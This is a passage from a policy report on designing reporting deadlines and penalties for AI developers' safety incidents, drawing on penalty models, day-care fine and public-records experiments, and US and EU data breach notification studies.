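A daily penalty can backfire once a company has missed its deadline. Suppose the penalty is $1 million a day up to a cap of $100 million, and the company owes it for every day of delay even if it comes forward voluntarily. As before, *R* is $20 million. The incident has a 50% chance of coming out, but only after the penalty has reached its cap. Silence then costs the company $60 million on average, which is 50% of $120 million.

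| Days late | Cost of confessing | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $60 million |
| 20 | $40 million | $60 million |
| 40 | $60 million | $60 million |
| 60 | $80 million | $60 million |
| 100 or more | $120 million | $60 million |

For the first 40 days, the company's best choice is to report the incident immediately. After that, staying silent is cheaper, and the cost of reporting rises daily until the penalty reaches its cap. At the cap, a company that reports pays the full penalty for certain, but one that stays silent pays it only if the incident comes out, so the law gives the company no reason to report unless exposure is certain.

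Removing the cap would only postpone the problem, because each day would then add $1 million to the cost of confessing but only $500,000 to the average cost of staying silent.

Honest people can end up in this position too. A new chief lawyer might find in month six that a predecessor concealed an incident. If the clock starts when an incident occurs, a company that took three months to discover it would already be past the 40 days, so reporting would never have been in its financial interest.

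A one-off fine also discourages late disclosure as soon as the deadline passes, because a company that is one day late already owes the whole sum. California's maximum of $1 million matters little next to an *R* of $20 million. The attorney general could also seek less from a company that came forward, since the penalty depends on the violation's severity, but a company can't count on that.

The direct remedy is abatement, a reduced penalty for companies that report themselves. In the example, a company facing the capped penalty of $100 million reports itself only if it has to pay $40 million or less, so the regulator must waive at least 60%. Waiving the whole penalty would go too far, because a company could then stay silent until a journalist called and report itself without paying anything.

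A better design would use two daily rates, such as $100,000 if the company comes forward and $1 million if someone else exposes the incident. The lower rate still exceeds the $50,000 a day that the company gains by waiting, so the company still has a reason to report quickly. Confessing is now cheaper than staying silent for 400 days instead of 40, and it is always cheaper if the lower charge has its own cap below $40 million. Economists call this principle marginal deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell explain that someone choosing between two harmful acts responds to the difference between their expected sanctions. Here the two acts are reporting late and never reporting.

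The discount should shrink once a regulator has started to investigate. Kaplow and Shavell similarly argue that police should offer a large reduction for a confession when they have little evidence and a small one when they already have a strong case. Some immunity schemes for companies already work this way.

Audits help by making exposure more likely. If they raised the chance from 50% to 80%, the average cost of silence would rise to $96 million, and confession would be cheaper than silence for 76 days. But audits alone can't remove the trap, because confession still costs more than silence once the penalty reaches its cap.

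### How high fines produce useless reports

Companies often can't tell whether an event is reportable. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) models the effect of fines under this kind of uncertainty, using banks that must report suspected money laundering. A bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is criminal. The bank then decides whether to file a report, and the government decides how hard to investigate. A report is too short to convey how suspicious the bank is. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but never for a needless report.

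If the fine is too low, the bank doesn't monitor. If the fine is moderate, the bank monitors and reports only suspicious transactions, provided that filing a report costs enough compared with monitoring. If the fine is too high, the bank reports everything. Investigators then learn nothing from a report, and they prosecute no more laundering than they would without any reports. Takáts calls this rise and fall in useful information an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which raising tax rates eventually lowers revenue.

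American data fit the model. Fines from FinCEN, the US agency that collects these reports, grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This is weak evidence for the model, because the attacks of September 2001 changed a great deal for banks and investigators.

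Studies of other countries have mixed results. In *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, Unger and van Waarden (2009) found that companies in most countries filed more reports of lower quality because they feared sanctions, but not in the Netherlands. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Inspections may do less damage than fines because an inspector can look at how a bank chooses what to report, as well as what it missed.

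Suppose an AI developer has a harmless event that might count as reportable. Filing costs $10,000 in staff time, and a failure to file has a 50% chance of being discovered. With a $1 million penalty, the developer should file if the event has more than a 2% chance of being reportable. With a $300 million penalty, that threshold falls to one in 15,000.

But the $1 million penalty that justifies filing all these doubtful cases is far too small to make the developer report a serious incident for which *R* is $20 million. Setting the same penalty for every incident can therefore lead developers to file many trivial reports and still not report the worst incidents.

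Takáts suggests lower fines, a fee for each report, and a safe harbour that temporarily exempts banks that report well from fines. A fee seems wrong for AI, where regulators will probably get few reports at first and want to hear about near misses. Narrowing the definition of a reportable incident is another way to prevent over-reporting, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms. The state laws define a critical safety incident so narrowly that over-reporting seems unlikely to be their main problem.

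### Why a company might choose not to look

Under a discovery trigger, a developer has no deadline to meet until it discovers an incident. Suppose again that *R* is $20 million and that an incident has a 20% chance of coming out. A developer that doesn't search its records pays $4 million on average and no penalty, because it knew of nothing to report. If it searches, finds the incident and reports it, it pays $20 million. It is therefore better off searching only if what it learns is worth more than $16 million plus the cost of the search.

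Raising the penalty for concealment makes this worse. With a penalty of $1 million, a developer that searched would hide what it found, at an average cost of $4.2 million, only $200,000 more than if it hadn't searched. With a penalty of $80 million or more, it would report honestly, but searching would then cost it $16 million more than not searching.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found that firms investigate their products' risks more if they can keep bad findings to themselves. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers whatever a firm knows about those risks, but voluntary disclosure can sometimes be better for society because it encourages firms to learn more. The two rules have the same effect under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. Strict liability offers limited help with AI near misses,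 however, because there is no harm to pay for.

AI developers don't monitor everything their models do. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases, and Anthropic's offline monitoring doesn't cover all of the company's internal usage. This doesn't show that either company left the gaps to avoid reporting duties. Monitoring costs money, and Anthropic searched its old test records in July 2026 when it could have left them alone. But a discovery trigger gives companies no reason to close such gaps.

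A duty to monitor gives a company a reason to search its logs for incidents. A regulator can check whether the company is searching even if the regulator doesn't know of any particular incident, so neglect is very likely to be caught. If an annual audit would certainly reveal the neglect, a penalty of a little over $16 million plus the cost of searching would be enough to make the company in the example search. Without a strong penalty for concealment as well, though, the company will search but not report what it finds.

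Legislators could instead penalise firms for every unreported incident, whether or not they knew about it, as in Laube and Böhme's model. This pushes firms to look for incidents, but they may overinvest in doing so. Laube and Böhme's companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), finds that firms with a reporting duty can spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although the balance depends on how the authority enforces the duty. Penalising every unreported incident is also unfair to careful firms. The audits in Laube and Böhme's model can't distinguish concealment from ignorance, and in their numerical examples detection systems miss 20% of breaches, so even a diligent firm risks a sanction for breaches it didn't detect.

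Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in the *New York University Law Review*, analyse regimes that combine duties with a residual liability equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an offence causes $10 million of harm and authorities detect one in four such offences, the residual liability is $40 million, so the company pays for the harm on average. A version of this for AI could give companies separate reasons to monitor, report and prevent incidents.

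### What the models leave out

The simple model fixes the chance of exposure, but that chance depends partly on employees. If 50 people know about an incident and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. Protecting whistleblowers could therefore encourage honesty more than a larger fine would, although a company might respond by telling fewer people. Someone also has to follow up on leaks. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen says that the US Securities and Exchange Commission seems to get more whistleblower complaints than it can process. The AI-specific simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), where incidents occur at random, also leaves out whistleblowers, as well as failures that regulators uncover in audits.

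*R* also depends on how an incident comes out. *Crisis Communication in the Face of Data Breaches* (2024) reports that companies that disclosed breaches themselves had more control over the story in the media, while delays often drew harsh criticism. If exposure by someone else costs an extra $30 million in reputation, the penalty needed at a 20% chance of exposure falls from $80 million to $50 million. A company that deals with the same regulator for years has a further reason to be honest, since one discovered lie may bring closer inspections and less trust in its later reports. However, a careful developer may worry that filing many reports will make it look dangerous.

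The models also assume that a late company has chosen to be late. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, finds other causes, including the gap between what a forensic investigation produces and what a legal form requires. An investigation would still take time under a daily penalty, and a company might file a half-truth to stop the penalty, which none of these models allows. In Laube and Böhme's model, firms either report a breach or don't, and in Takáts's model, banks can file too many reports but not misleading ones.

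The models treat a penalty only as a cost, but a fine can also change how people see an obligation. When day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late.

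## Experiments on fines, deadlines and confession

The day-care study is the best-known evidence that penalizing lateness can increase it, but its subjects were parents. None of the experiments described here tested a daily penalty for a company's late incident reports. They tested small fines, legal demands, deadlines and rewards for confessing, mostly on people or public bodies with much less at stake than an AI developer.

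### The day-care fine

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine after week 16. The table shows the average weekly number of late pickups per centre.

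| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, and the data fit both. Parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and they may have concluded from the fine that paying 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. Or they may have felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and stopped feeling bad once they were paying.

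The fine was a poor model of a daily penalty. A parent who came 30 minutes late owed the same as one who came ten minutes late, so after the first ten minutes parents had no financial reason to hurry. The amount was also close to a market price, since a babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The study counted late pickups without measuring their length, so it doesn't show whether delays became longer or shorter. It also has no bearing on concealment, because the staff saw every parent who came late.

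Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They mention that many American centres charge large fees in proportion to the delay and seem to have few late parents, though they did not measure this.

The sample was small, and an earlier draft of *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) included a seventh centre with the fine, where late pickups hardly changed (6.25 a week before the fine and 6.3 during it). The published version omits this centre, probably because its records had gaps. That version mentions two centres with incomplete records, while the draft mentions only one. Including the seventh centre would not have changed the conclusion, since the average would still have risen from 7.8 to 14.9 late pickups a week.

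Later survey experiments did not reproduce the Haifa result. Online respondents who imagined being day-care parents said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and others who imagined filing a tax return said they would comply better with one. Both effects disappeared once the fine was removed. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behavior in Haifa, but they are a reason to doubt that small fines generally backfire.

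### A fine that grew with the delay

Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied a fine much more like a daily penalty. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began charging parents for each quarter-hour, or part of one, that they were late collecting children from its 32 leisure centres. The rate ranged from €1 to €10, depending on family income. A family's first delay of the year was free if it lasted no more than 15 minutes and the family was not late again. The town could also exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late.

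Late pickups fell by about 40%, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The 2012 figure is extrapolated from the 11 centres that had kept usable records. Late pickups at those 11 centres fell similarly, from 271 in the first five months of 2012 to 157 in the same months of 2013. The true fall may be larger, because staff recorded lateness less carefully before the town billed for it.

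It is unclear whether the remaining delays became shorter. Deschamps and Pénin report that the average fell from 14 minutes to 12.9, but their totals for 2013 (2,555 minutes and 157 late pickups) give an average of about 16. Fewer parents were late, but those who were may not have hurried more than before. This matters for daily penalties, which are supposed to keep encouraging disclosure after the deadline has passed.

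It is also uncertain whether the growing charge caused the improvement, because Asnières had no control group and the town did several other things at the same time. It spent a year designing the scheme with a working group that included parents, and it justified the charge by the burden on staff rather than the cost. Deschamps and Pénin think that this preserved the parents' sense of duty, and that the vague threat of exclusion kept them from treating the charge as the worst that could happen.

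### Reminders and legal demands

Other experiments reminded people of an existing duty without changing the penalty. In a 2014 randomised trial, Maruani and colleagues emailed researchers who had completed Phase IV trials (studies of medicines already on the market) to remind them of their legal duty to post the results. Six months later, results were available for 24% of these trials and 14% of those in the control group, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*.

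American law already allowed a daily penalty for unposted trial results. If an email reminder could still make a difference, some researchers had presumably forgotten the duty or kept putting it off, rather than deciding that compliance costs too much. However, about three quarters of the trials in the reminder group still had no posted results. Reminders are also hard to send on a large scale because the registry removes contact details once a trial is complete.

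Researchers have also run experiments on freedom of information laws, which let people request records from public bodies. For *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, Worthy, John and Vannoni emailed 4,312 English parish councils, the lowest tier of local government, in June 2015 and asked for a chart of their councillors and roles. Half the councils received a formal request under the law, which allows 20 working days for an answer. The rest were asked informally and told that the request was not a legal one. Of the councils that received the formal request, about 20% answered and 9% sent the chart. Of those asked informally, 9% answered and 3% sent the chart.

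A repeat of this experiment with 389 Dutch municipalities had far higher response rates, perhaps because Dutch municipalities are larger and have trained staff, but the formal request again did better. In Slovakia, researchers asked 800 cities for either a little information or a lot, and reminded half of each group about the law. The Brechner Center's *Study* (2025) reports that the reminder more than doubled the response to large requests.

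| What the researchers measured | Without a legal demand or reminder | With one |
|---|---|---|
| English parish councils that answered | 9% | 20% |
| Dutch municipalities that answered | 65% | 89% |
| Slovak cities that answered a large request | 23% | 48% |
| Phase IV trials with posted results after six months | 14% | 24% |

These percentages measure whether people responded, and Worthy and colleagues counted replies for almost two months, well past the legal deadline. A few experiments measured speed. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found that American municipalities sent a first reply sooner when the request was formal. *Institutional Pressures and Bureaucratic Responsiveness*, an experiment with 949 Chinese agencies, found that legal pressure made agencies more likely to respond within the legal time limit and to provide the information. The increase in information provided suggests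 that pressure to answer on time need not produce empty answers.

Threats also seem to help people obtain records. Cuillier's *Honey v. vinegar* describes two experiments in which a journalist requested records with either a friendly letter or one that hinted at litigation. In the first, the journalist asked all the police agencies in one American state for their reports on the use of force. In the second, the journalist asked school districts for superintendents' contracts. The Student Press Law Center's *Need public records?* (2010) quotes Cuillier's conclusion that threatening letters brought faster responses, lower copying fees and the requested records.

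It is less clear how much the size of the threat matters. Cuillier (2019), in *Bigger Stick, Better Compliance?*, analysed more than 7,000 public records requests to American state agencies. Compliance was higher in states where an agency that loses in court must pay the requester's legal fees. But those states also tended to be more liberal and to have less perceived corruption, so the fee rule may not be the cause.

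People may respond more to personal consequences than to a charge to their institution's budget. Worthy and colleagues cite an Indian experiment in which people used information requests to speed up their voter registration. The requests were "almost as effective as bribery" because officials feared that ignoring them would harm their careers.

### Do deadlines work on their own?

A formal information request combines a deadline with a legal duty and a right of appeal, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the deadline. Some others come closer, including one in Buenos Aires in which researchers redesigned the internal notices that tell civil servants to answer information requests. The new notices made the deadlines more prominent and appealed to social norms and possible losses. The Inter-American Development Bank's *When a Better Notice Changes How Civil Servants Work* (2026)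 reports that the responses clustered at the final deadline, as the simple model of a daily penalty would predict.

A randomised trial of payment notices for speeding fines found that emphasising the consequences of not paying had an effect, but emphasising the deadline alone did not. This suggests that a deadline works only if people have noticed the penalty for missing it.

The experiments by Luo and Mortimer (2016) are especially relevant because they involved firms. A large stock-photo agency sent payment demands to companies it had found using its pictures without a licence. Cutting the amount substantially led only slightly more of them to settle. A message that pointed out the reduction and acknowledged that the infringement might have been unintentional had a large effect, and adding a deadline increased it further. Luo and Mortimer suggest that a lower price makes settling more attractive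 but also makes the agency seem less likely to escalate.

Regulators could copy the wording at almost no cost. A company that has missed a reporting deadline may find it easier to report if the regulator's letter acknowledges that the lapse could be an honest mistake and sets a date for replying. But the agency already had evidence against these firms, so it did not have to persuade any of them to reveal a secret.

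None of these studies compares a short deadline with a long one, so they can't help legislators choose between California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours.

### Confession in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on confession concern price-fixing. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) had participants in Stockholm and Rome play competing firms that could form illegal cartels to keep prices high and could also report them. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels, but the remaining cartels charged higher prices because members used reports and the resulting fines to punish partners who undercut them. Leniency for those who confessed deterred more cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. When the experimenters paid a reward for reporting, participants reported cartels systematically and prices fell.

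These results support the prediction that both the size of the fine and the treatment of people who confess matter. They also show that people can use a reporting scheme for purposes its designers did not intend.

However, a cartel member has a special reason to confess because another member might do so first. A developer that alone knows about an incident has no such rival. The nearest equivalent is an employee who might go to the authorities, so the experiment is probably better evidence for paying whistleblowers than for offering discounts to companies.

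### From parents and councils to AI developers

In most of these experiments, someone already knew what was missing. The researchers knew which councils had received their emails, and the photo agency knew which firms had used its pictures. A regulator can't send a reminder about an incident that only the developer knows about. A formal demand with a deadline and a credible threat would therefore probably help most with documents a regulator already expects, as would a forward-looking daily penalty.

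The respondents also had little to lose by answering. A chart of parish councillors embarrasses nobody, whereas an incident report can seriously harm a developer. Police reports on the use of force are a better comparison. Threats worked in that experiment, which is reassuring, but the requester still knew what to ask for.

Much of the silence from councils looks like neglect. Parish clerks often work part-time, and some of the emails probably went to junk folders. A large AI company has lawyers who track deadlines, so reminders should make less difference to it. Its delays are more likely to come from a long investigation or a decision to wait.

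The day-care effect could be weaker or stronger in a company. A company's lawyers probably feel less guilty about being late than a parent facing a tired teacher, so a fine would remove less guilt. But the engineers who discover an incident may feel strongly that they owe others a warning, and a small fixed penalty could help a colleague argue that a delay is merely an expense.

The other explanation for the day-care result, that parents learned the worst that could happen, fits companies fairly well. Their lawyers can look up California's $1 million maximum for a late report. A larger cap, or a power to take more serious action against repeat offenders, would make the worst outcome less reassuring to them.

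There are too few frontier developers for regulators to easily settle these questions with a randomised trial. Data breach laws cover far more companies, and some states, including Florida, have changed their reporting deadlines, so researchers can compare how quickly companies reported before and after the change.

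## Data breach notices: studies of timing

American companies typically take about a month to tell people that their personal data has been exposed. Researchers have found only weak evidence that a legal deadline makes them faster, partly because the usual comparison between states is a poor test. Studies of this delay don't separate states with daily penalties from the rest, so they provide less evidence about penalties than about deadlines.

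### The main deadlines

| Rule | Deadline | What starts it | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | 72 hours | Becoming aware of the breach | National privacy regulator |
| US health data law, HIPAA | 60 days | Discovery | The people affected |
| US state laws with a fixed number | Usually 30 to 60 days | Discovery or determination | The people affected, often the attorney general |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days | Determining that the incident is material | Investors |
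| US critical infrastructure rule (unfinished in September 2026) | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred, or the payment | Federal cybersecurity agency |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues (2023) explain in *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* that an organisation can send a short first notice and add details later, but must give reasons if it misses the deadline. It must also record every breach, including those it doesn't report, so a regulator can later check what it left out.

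In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring a notice only when a breach is likely to pose a high risk, according to LexBlog (2025). The bill belongs to the same Digital Omnibus package as the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, but it has moved more slowly. In summer 2026, Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reported that it was still awaiting a committee decision in the European Parliament. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make very little difference because first reports are brief anyway. The higher threshold would probably matter more, since it would eliminate many reports.

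Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026) counts only 20 US states with a numeric deadline for telling consumers about a breach. Most of the others use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". California adopted a 30-day limit in 2025. The federal cyber reporting rule for critical infrastructure, which covers 16 sectors, has taken much longer than planned. CISA, the agency responsible, expected to finish it in September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), but it was still unfinished on 21 September, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026).

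The SEC's four-day deadline is less strict than it looks, because it begins only when a company determines that an incident is material, meaning important to investors. Companies can also disclose an incident under a voluntary heading without making that determination. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that disclosed a new incident after April 2024, of which 26 used the voluntary heading and 15 the mandatory one. Many of the 26 incidents may have been minor, but the figures show how often a deadline does not apply when it depends on a company's own determination. According to Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026), five trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to repeal the rule.

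### From discovery to notice

The most detailed measurements come from *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* (Bisogni, 2016), which covers 445 letters that companies sent to consumers in 2014. The letters came from California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont, the only states whose attorneys general published them that year. After removing six outliers, Bisogni could measure the time from discovery to notice for 266 letters. The median was 32.5 days and the average was 38. About 53% took more than 30 days, 32% more than 45 and 14% more than 60.

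These figures may be too low. Only 272 of the 445 letters gave the date of discovery, and a company that had waited four months had a reason to leave it out.

*Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017), a follow-up study of 430 letters from the same states and year, found an average delay of 44 days. None of the factors tested, which were the company's industry, the state and the type of breach, helped to predict the delay. The study concluded that no provision of the four states' laws made companies send notices faster.

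This is a weak test of deadlines. Of the four states, only Vermont had a numeric limit, 45 days, so the comparison rests on a single state. National companies also tend to make such comparisons unreliable. A company with customers in both Vermont and Maryland may send all its letters at once to meet Vermont's deadline. The deadline could then speed up notices in both states without producing any difference between them.

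A broader comparison, IAPP's *Are organizations compliant with data breach notification timeframes*, has the same difficulty. Most organisations took about as long under vague laws as under laws with a fixed number of days, but 11% were slower under the vague ones. This is some evidence that a fixed deadline helps. National companies tend to follow the strictest law, which may have hidden a larger effect.

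Delays in California, which had no numeric limit at the time, seem to have been longer in a later collection of notices. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) reports an average of 62 days from identifying a breach to sending the notice. Half of the breaches were identified within 20 days of starting, but the median time from breach to notice was 102 days, so in ordinary cases reporting seems to have added at least as much delay as detection. The average time to detect a breach was much longer than the median, at 102 days, because some breaches went unnoticed for a very long time.

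Researchers often cannot separate the time taken to discover a breach from the time taken to report it once discovered. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023), a study of eight states, measured the whole time from breach to report because only Maine had three years of discovery dates. With such data, researchers cannot tell whether a shorter total time comes from better monitoring software or faster reporting. The reporting forms for the new AI laws could create the same problem, since they need not ask for the discovery date.

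### Do companies wait for the deadline?

If companies wait until the last permitted day, as the economic models suggest, notices should bunch just before the deadline. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues report that American companies on average took the maximum time the law allowed. Bisogni and colleagues also note that five of the seven states with numeric limits at the time allowed 45 days, close to the 44-day average in their study. But an average near the limit does not establish bunching, because the average would also be 44 days if half of companies reported after five days and half after 83.

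Bisogni's figures for healthcare are more informative. Healthcare providers are subject to HIPAA's 60-day limit, and most states exempt companies that comply with such federal laws from some or all of their own breach rules. If the federal deadline matters, an unusual number of healthcare notices should arrive shortly before day 60. One can work this out from the percentages that Bisogni gives for each industry:

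| Sender | Letters | Sent 46 to 60 days after discovery | Sent after more than 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare providers | 59 | 19 (32%) | 7 (12%) |
| All others | 207 | 29 (14%) | 29 (14%) |

Healthcare providers were more than twice as likely as others to send their letters in the two weeks or so before the 60-day federal limit. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a sample this small. It suggests that the limit influences timing, though not entirely for the better, since healthcare providers were also slower than average overall (a median of 39 days). Some of them may have treated 60 days as the time they were entitled to take. Medical records could also take longer to investigate. Daily counts would show any bunching before the limit much more clearly than a 15-day window.

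### Washington's change from 45 to 30 days

Comparing one state before and after it changes its deadline avoids some of these problems. Washington cut its limit from 45 to 30 days on 1 March 2020. But the same law also widened the definition of personal information to include birth dates, passport numbers, medical histories and account passwords (Washington State Attorney General's Office, *New data breach protections*, 2020). Two of the breaches in that year's report, which together affected nearly 250,000 residents, would not have counted under the old definition.

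The number of breaches reported to the state fell from 60 in 2019 to 51 in 2020, then rose to 280 in 2021. The new deadline should not be credited with the rise. Ransomware attacks accounted for 150 of the 2021 notices, and Dissent (2021) notes in *Washington State Data Breaches in 2021* that a significant proportion came from one attack on Blackbaud, a software supplier with many clients. The pandemic also began within weeks of the change, and it affected both the attacks and the companies' ability to investigate them.

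Washington State publishes yearly figures on how long data breaches last, but these don't measure how long companies take to report them. *Data breach live statistics* (Washington State Attorney General's Office) defines a breach's "life cycle" as the time to discover it plus the time to contain it. Dissent (2020), in *Washington State Attorney General's Office 2019 Data Breach Report*, reports that the average life cycle rose from 139 days in 2018 to 277 in 2019, mostly because companies took longer to discover breaches.

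The State of Washington's *Data Breach Notifications Affecting Washington Residents* has the data for a proper test. It records when each company became aware of a breach, when it told the attorney general, and the number of days before notification. The attorney general's annual reports don't run such a test, but a researcher could do so by keeping only the breaches that both the old and new definitions cover, counting all the Blackbaud notices as one event, and comparing the change in Washington with the change in a state that kept its old deadline.

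A company can also take longer than 30 days if it needs the time to determine a breach's scope and restore its systems, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. In one record reproduced by Apify's *WA Data Breach Notifications*, a business services company learned of a ransomware attack on 7 December 2025 and notified the state on 9 September 2026, 276 days later. The record doesn't show whether an exception applied.

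California's new 30-day limit may allow a cleaner test. The state has published breach letters for years, and more than half of the letters in Bisogni's four-state sample took longer than 30 days, so the limit could speed up many notices. If a breach affects 500 or more Californians, the law also requires the company to notify the attorney general within 15 days of telling consumers.

### Penalties and fines for lateness

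Bisogni and colleagues also examined whether penalties affect how many breaches become public. They compared the number of known breaches per company across states in 2014 and 2015, allowing for differences between industries. States that capped their penalties had about 5% fewer known breaches than states that didn't, and states that let consumers sue had about 13% more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The range of uncertainty for caps ran from 20% fewer to 12% more, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

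The study assumes that companies in the same industry suffer breaches at the same rate everywhere. It also assigns each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters, although which law applies depends on where the affected customers live. It counts only breaches that became public, so it leaves out any that a company reported quietly or never discovered.

None of these studies isolates the effect of daily penalties. Florida fines companies by the day, but it was not among the seven states that Bisogni and colleagues list as publishing breach letters, so its companies are hard to study. Texas allows penalties of up to $100 a day for each person a company should have notified, with a cap of $250,000 per breach. At the maximum rate, a company that failed to notify 100 people would reach the cap after 25 days, but one that failed to notify 2,500 people would reach it after one day,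 so for large breaches the penalty is effectively a one-time fine.

National companies would again distort a comparison between Florida or Texas and other states, because they face these penalties wherever they are based. Bisogni estimates that about 15% of the letters he studied came from local businesses such as gyms and medical centres. Comparing only businesses like these would be fairer, but it would require many years of letters.

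Legislators seem more comfortable with daily penalties for missing registrations, as with New York's AI disclosure statements. The *2024 Data Breach Report* (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2024) lists four states that penalize data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, for each day they fail to register. The daily penalties range from $50 in Vermont to $500 in Oregon. Both states cap the total at $10,000 a year, which Oregon's penalty reaches after 20 days and Vermont's after 200.

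European regulators have fined companies for reporting data breaches late. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. Criminals had tricked hotel staff into giving up their passwords and obtained the data of more than 4,000 customers. The company learned of the breach on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February. The Irish regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for keeping poor records of a breach and reporting it about two days late, on 8 January 2019. A bug had made some users' private posts public.

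Booking.com's fine thus works out to about €22,000 for each day it was late, and Twitter's to about €225,000. Neither fine was calculated by the day, and the two breaches differed in many ways besides the delay. But a company that is already late could tell little from these fines about what another day would cost.

The Twitter case also depended on when the notice period began. Twitter's Irish subsidiary was legally responsible for the notice, and its data protection officer heard about the bug only on 7 January. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January, when lawyers at the American parent company were already treating the bug as an incident. AI developers with several subsidiaries could face the same argument about whose knowledge starts the notice period.

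Both companies had reported the breaches themselves, as companies fined for lateness usually have. A list of such fines is therefore weak evidence of how many companies stayed silent, or of whether any did so because of the fines.

### What companies leave out

Some companies keep serious breaches secret. Hackers took the data of 57 million Uber users and drivers in October 2016. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and the public learned of the breach only in November 2017. Bisogni reports that a security firm, ThreatTrack, surveyed 200 security professionals at American companies in 2013, and 57% said they had dealt with a breach their company did not disclose. The figure is only a rough guide, because some of those breaches may not have been reportable and ThreatTrack sold security products.

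Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared how share prices responded to attacks that companies disclosed and to attacks that companies withheld but others later revealed. Prices fell by about 0.7% after disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered, which suggests that companies withheld the more damaging attacks. Amir and his colleagues estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors see about a 40% chance that one has happened.

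That fits the prediction that a company reports an attack when it expects it to become public. However, the study could only include withheld attacks that later became public. Large attacks are probably more likely to leak than small ones, so the average withheld attack may be less serious than those in the sample.

*Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (Foerderer and Schuetz, 2022) found evidence that companies time breach announcements to busy news days, when fewer people will notice. A 60-day limit gives a company about 40 working days to choose from, while a 72-hour limit leaves almost no choice. A short deadline for public notices could therefore make this tactic harder, but a short deadline for confidential reports to a regulator would not.

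The letters often omit useful facts. Of the 445 letters in Bisogni's sample, 70 gave neither the date of the breach nor the date of its discovery, and only 166 gave both. None told consumers how many records the breach had exposed, although companies often gave that number to the attorney general at the same time. Bisogni classified 103 letters (23%) as playing down the breach, either by making light of the risk or by being so vague that a reader might take the letter for junk mail.

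Reassuring language was most common where the company was most clearly at fault. It appeared in 45% of letters about accidental disclosures, such as an email to the wrong person, but in only 18% of letters about hacking. Bisogni sees this as an attempt to limit the blame. Another explanation is that an email to the wrong person is usually less dangerous than a theft, so a reassuring letter may be honest.

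Only 15 state laws specified what a letter had to contain, and four of those required the date of the breach. Missing information is easier to fix than concealment, because an official can see when a field on a form is empty. Washington's attorney general introduced a standard online form in 2021 and reports that notices have since become more accurate and complete.

Early notices can still contain honest mistakes. Washington State first counted 4.06 million notices sent to its residents in 2023, then raised the figure to 4.52 million as companies supplied more information. A regulator who treated companies' first numbers as final would have missed about a tenth of the notices.

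### Too many reports

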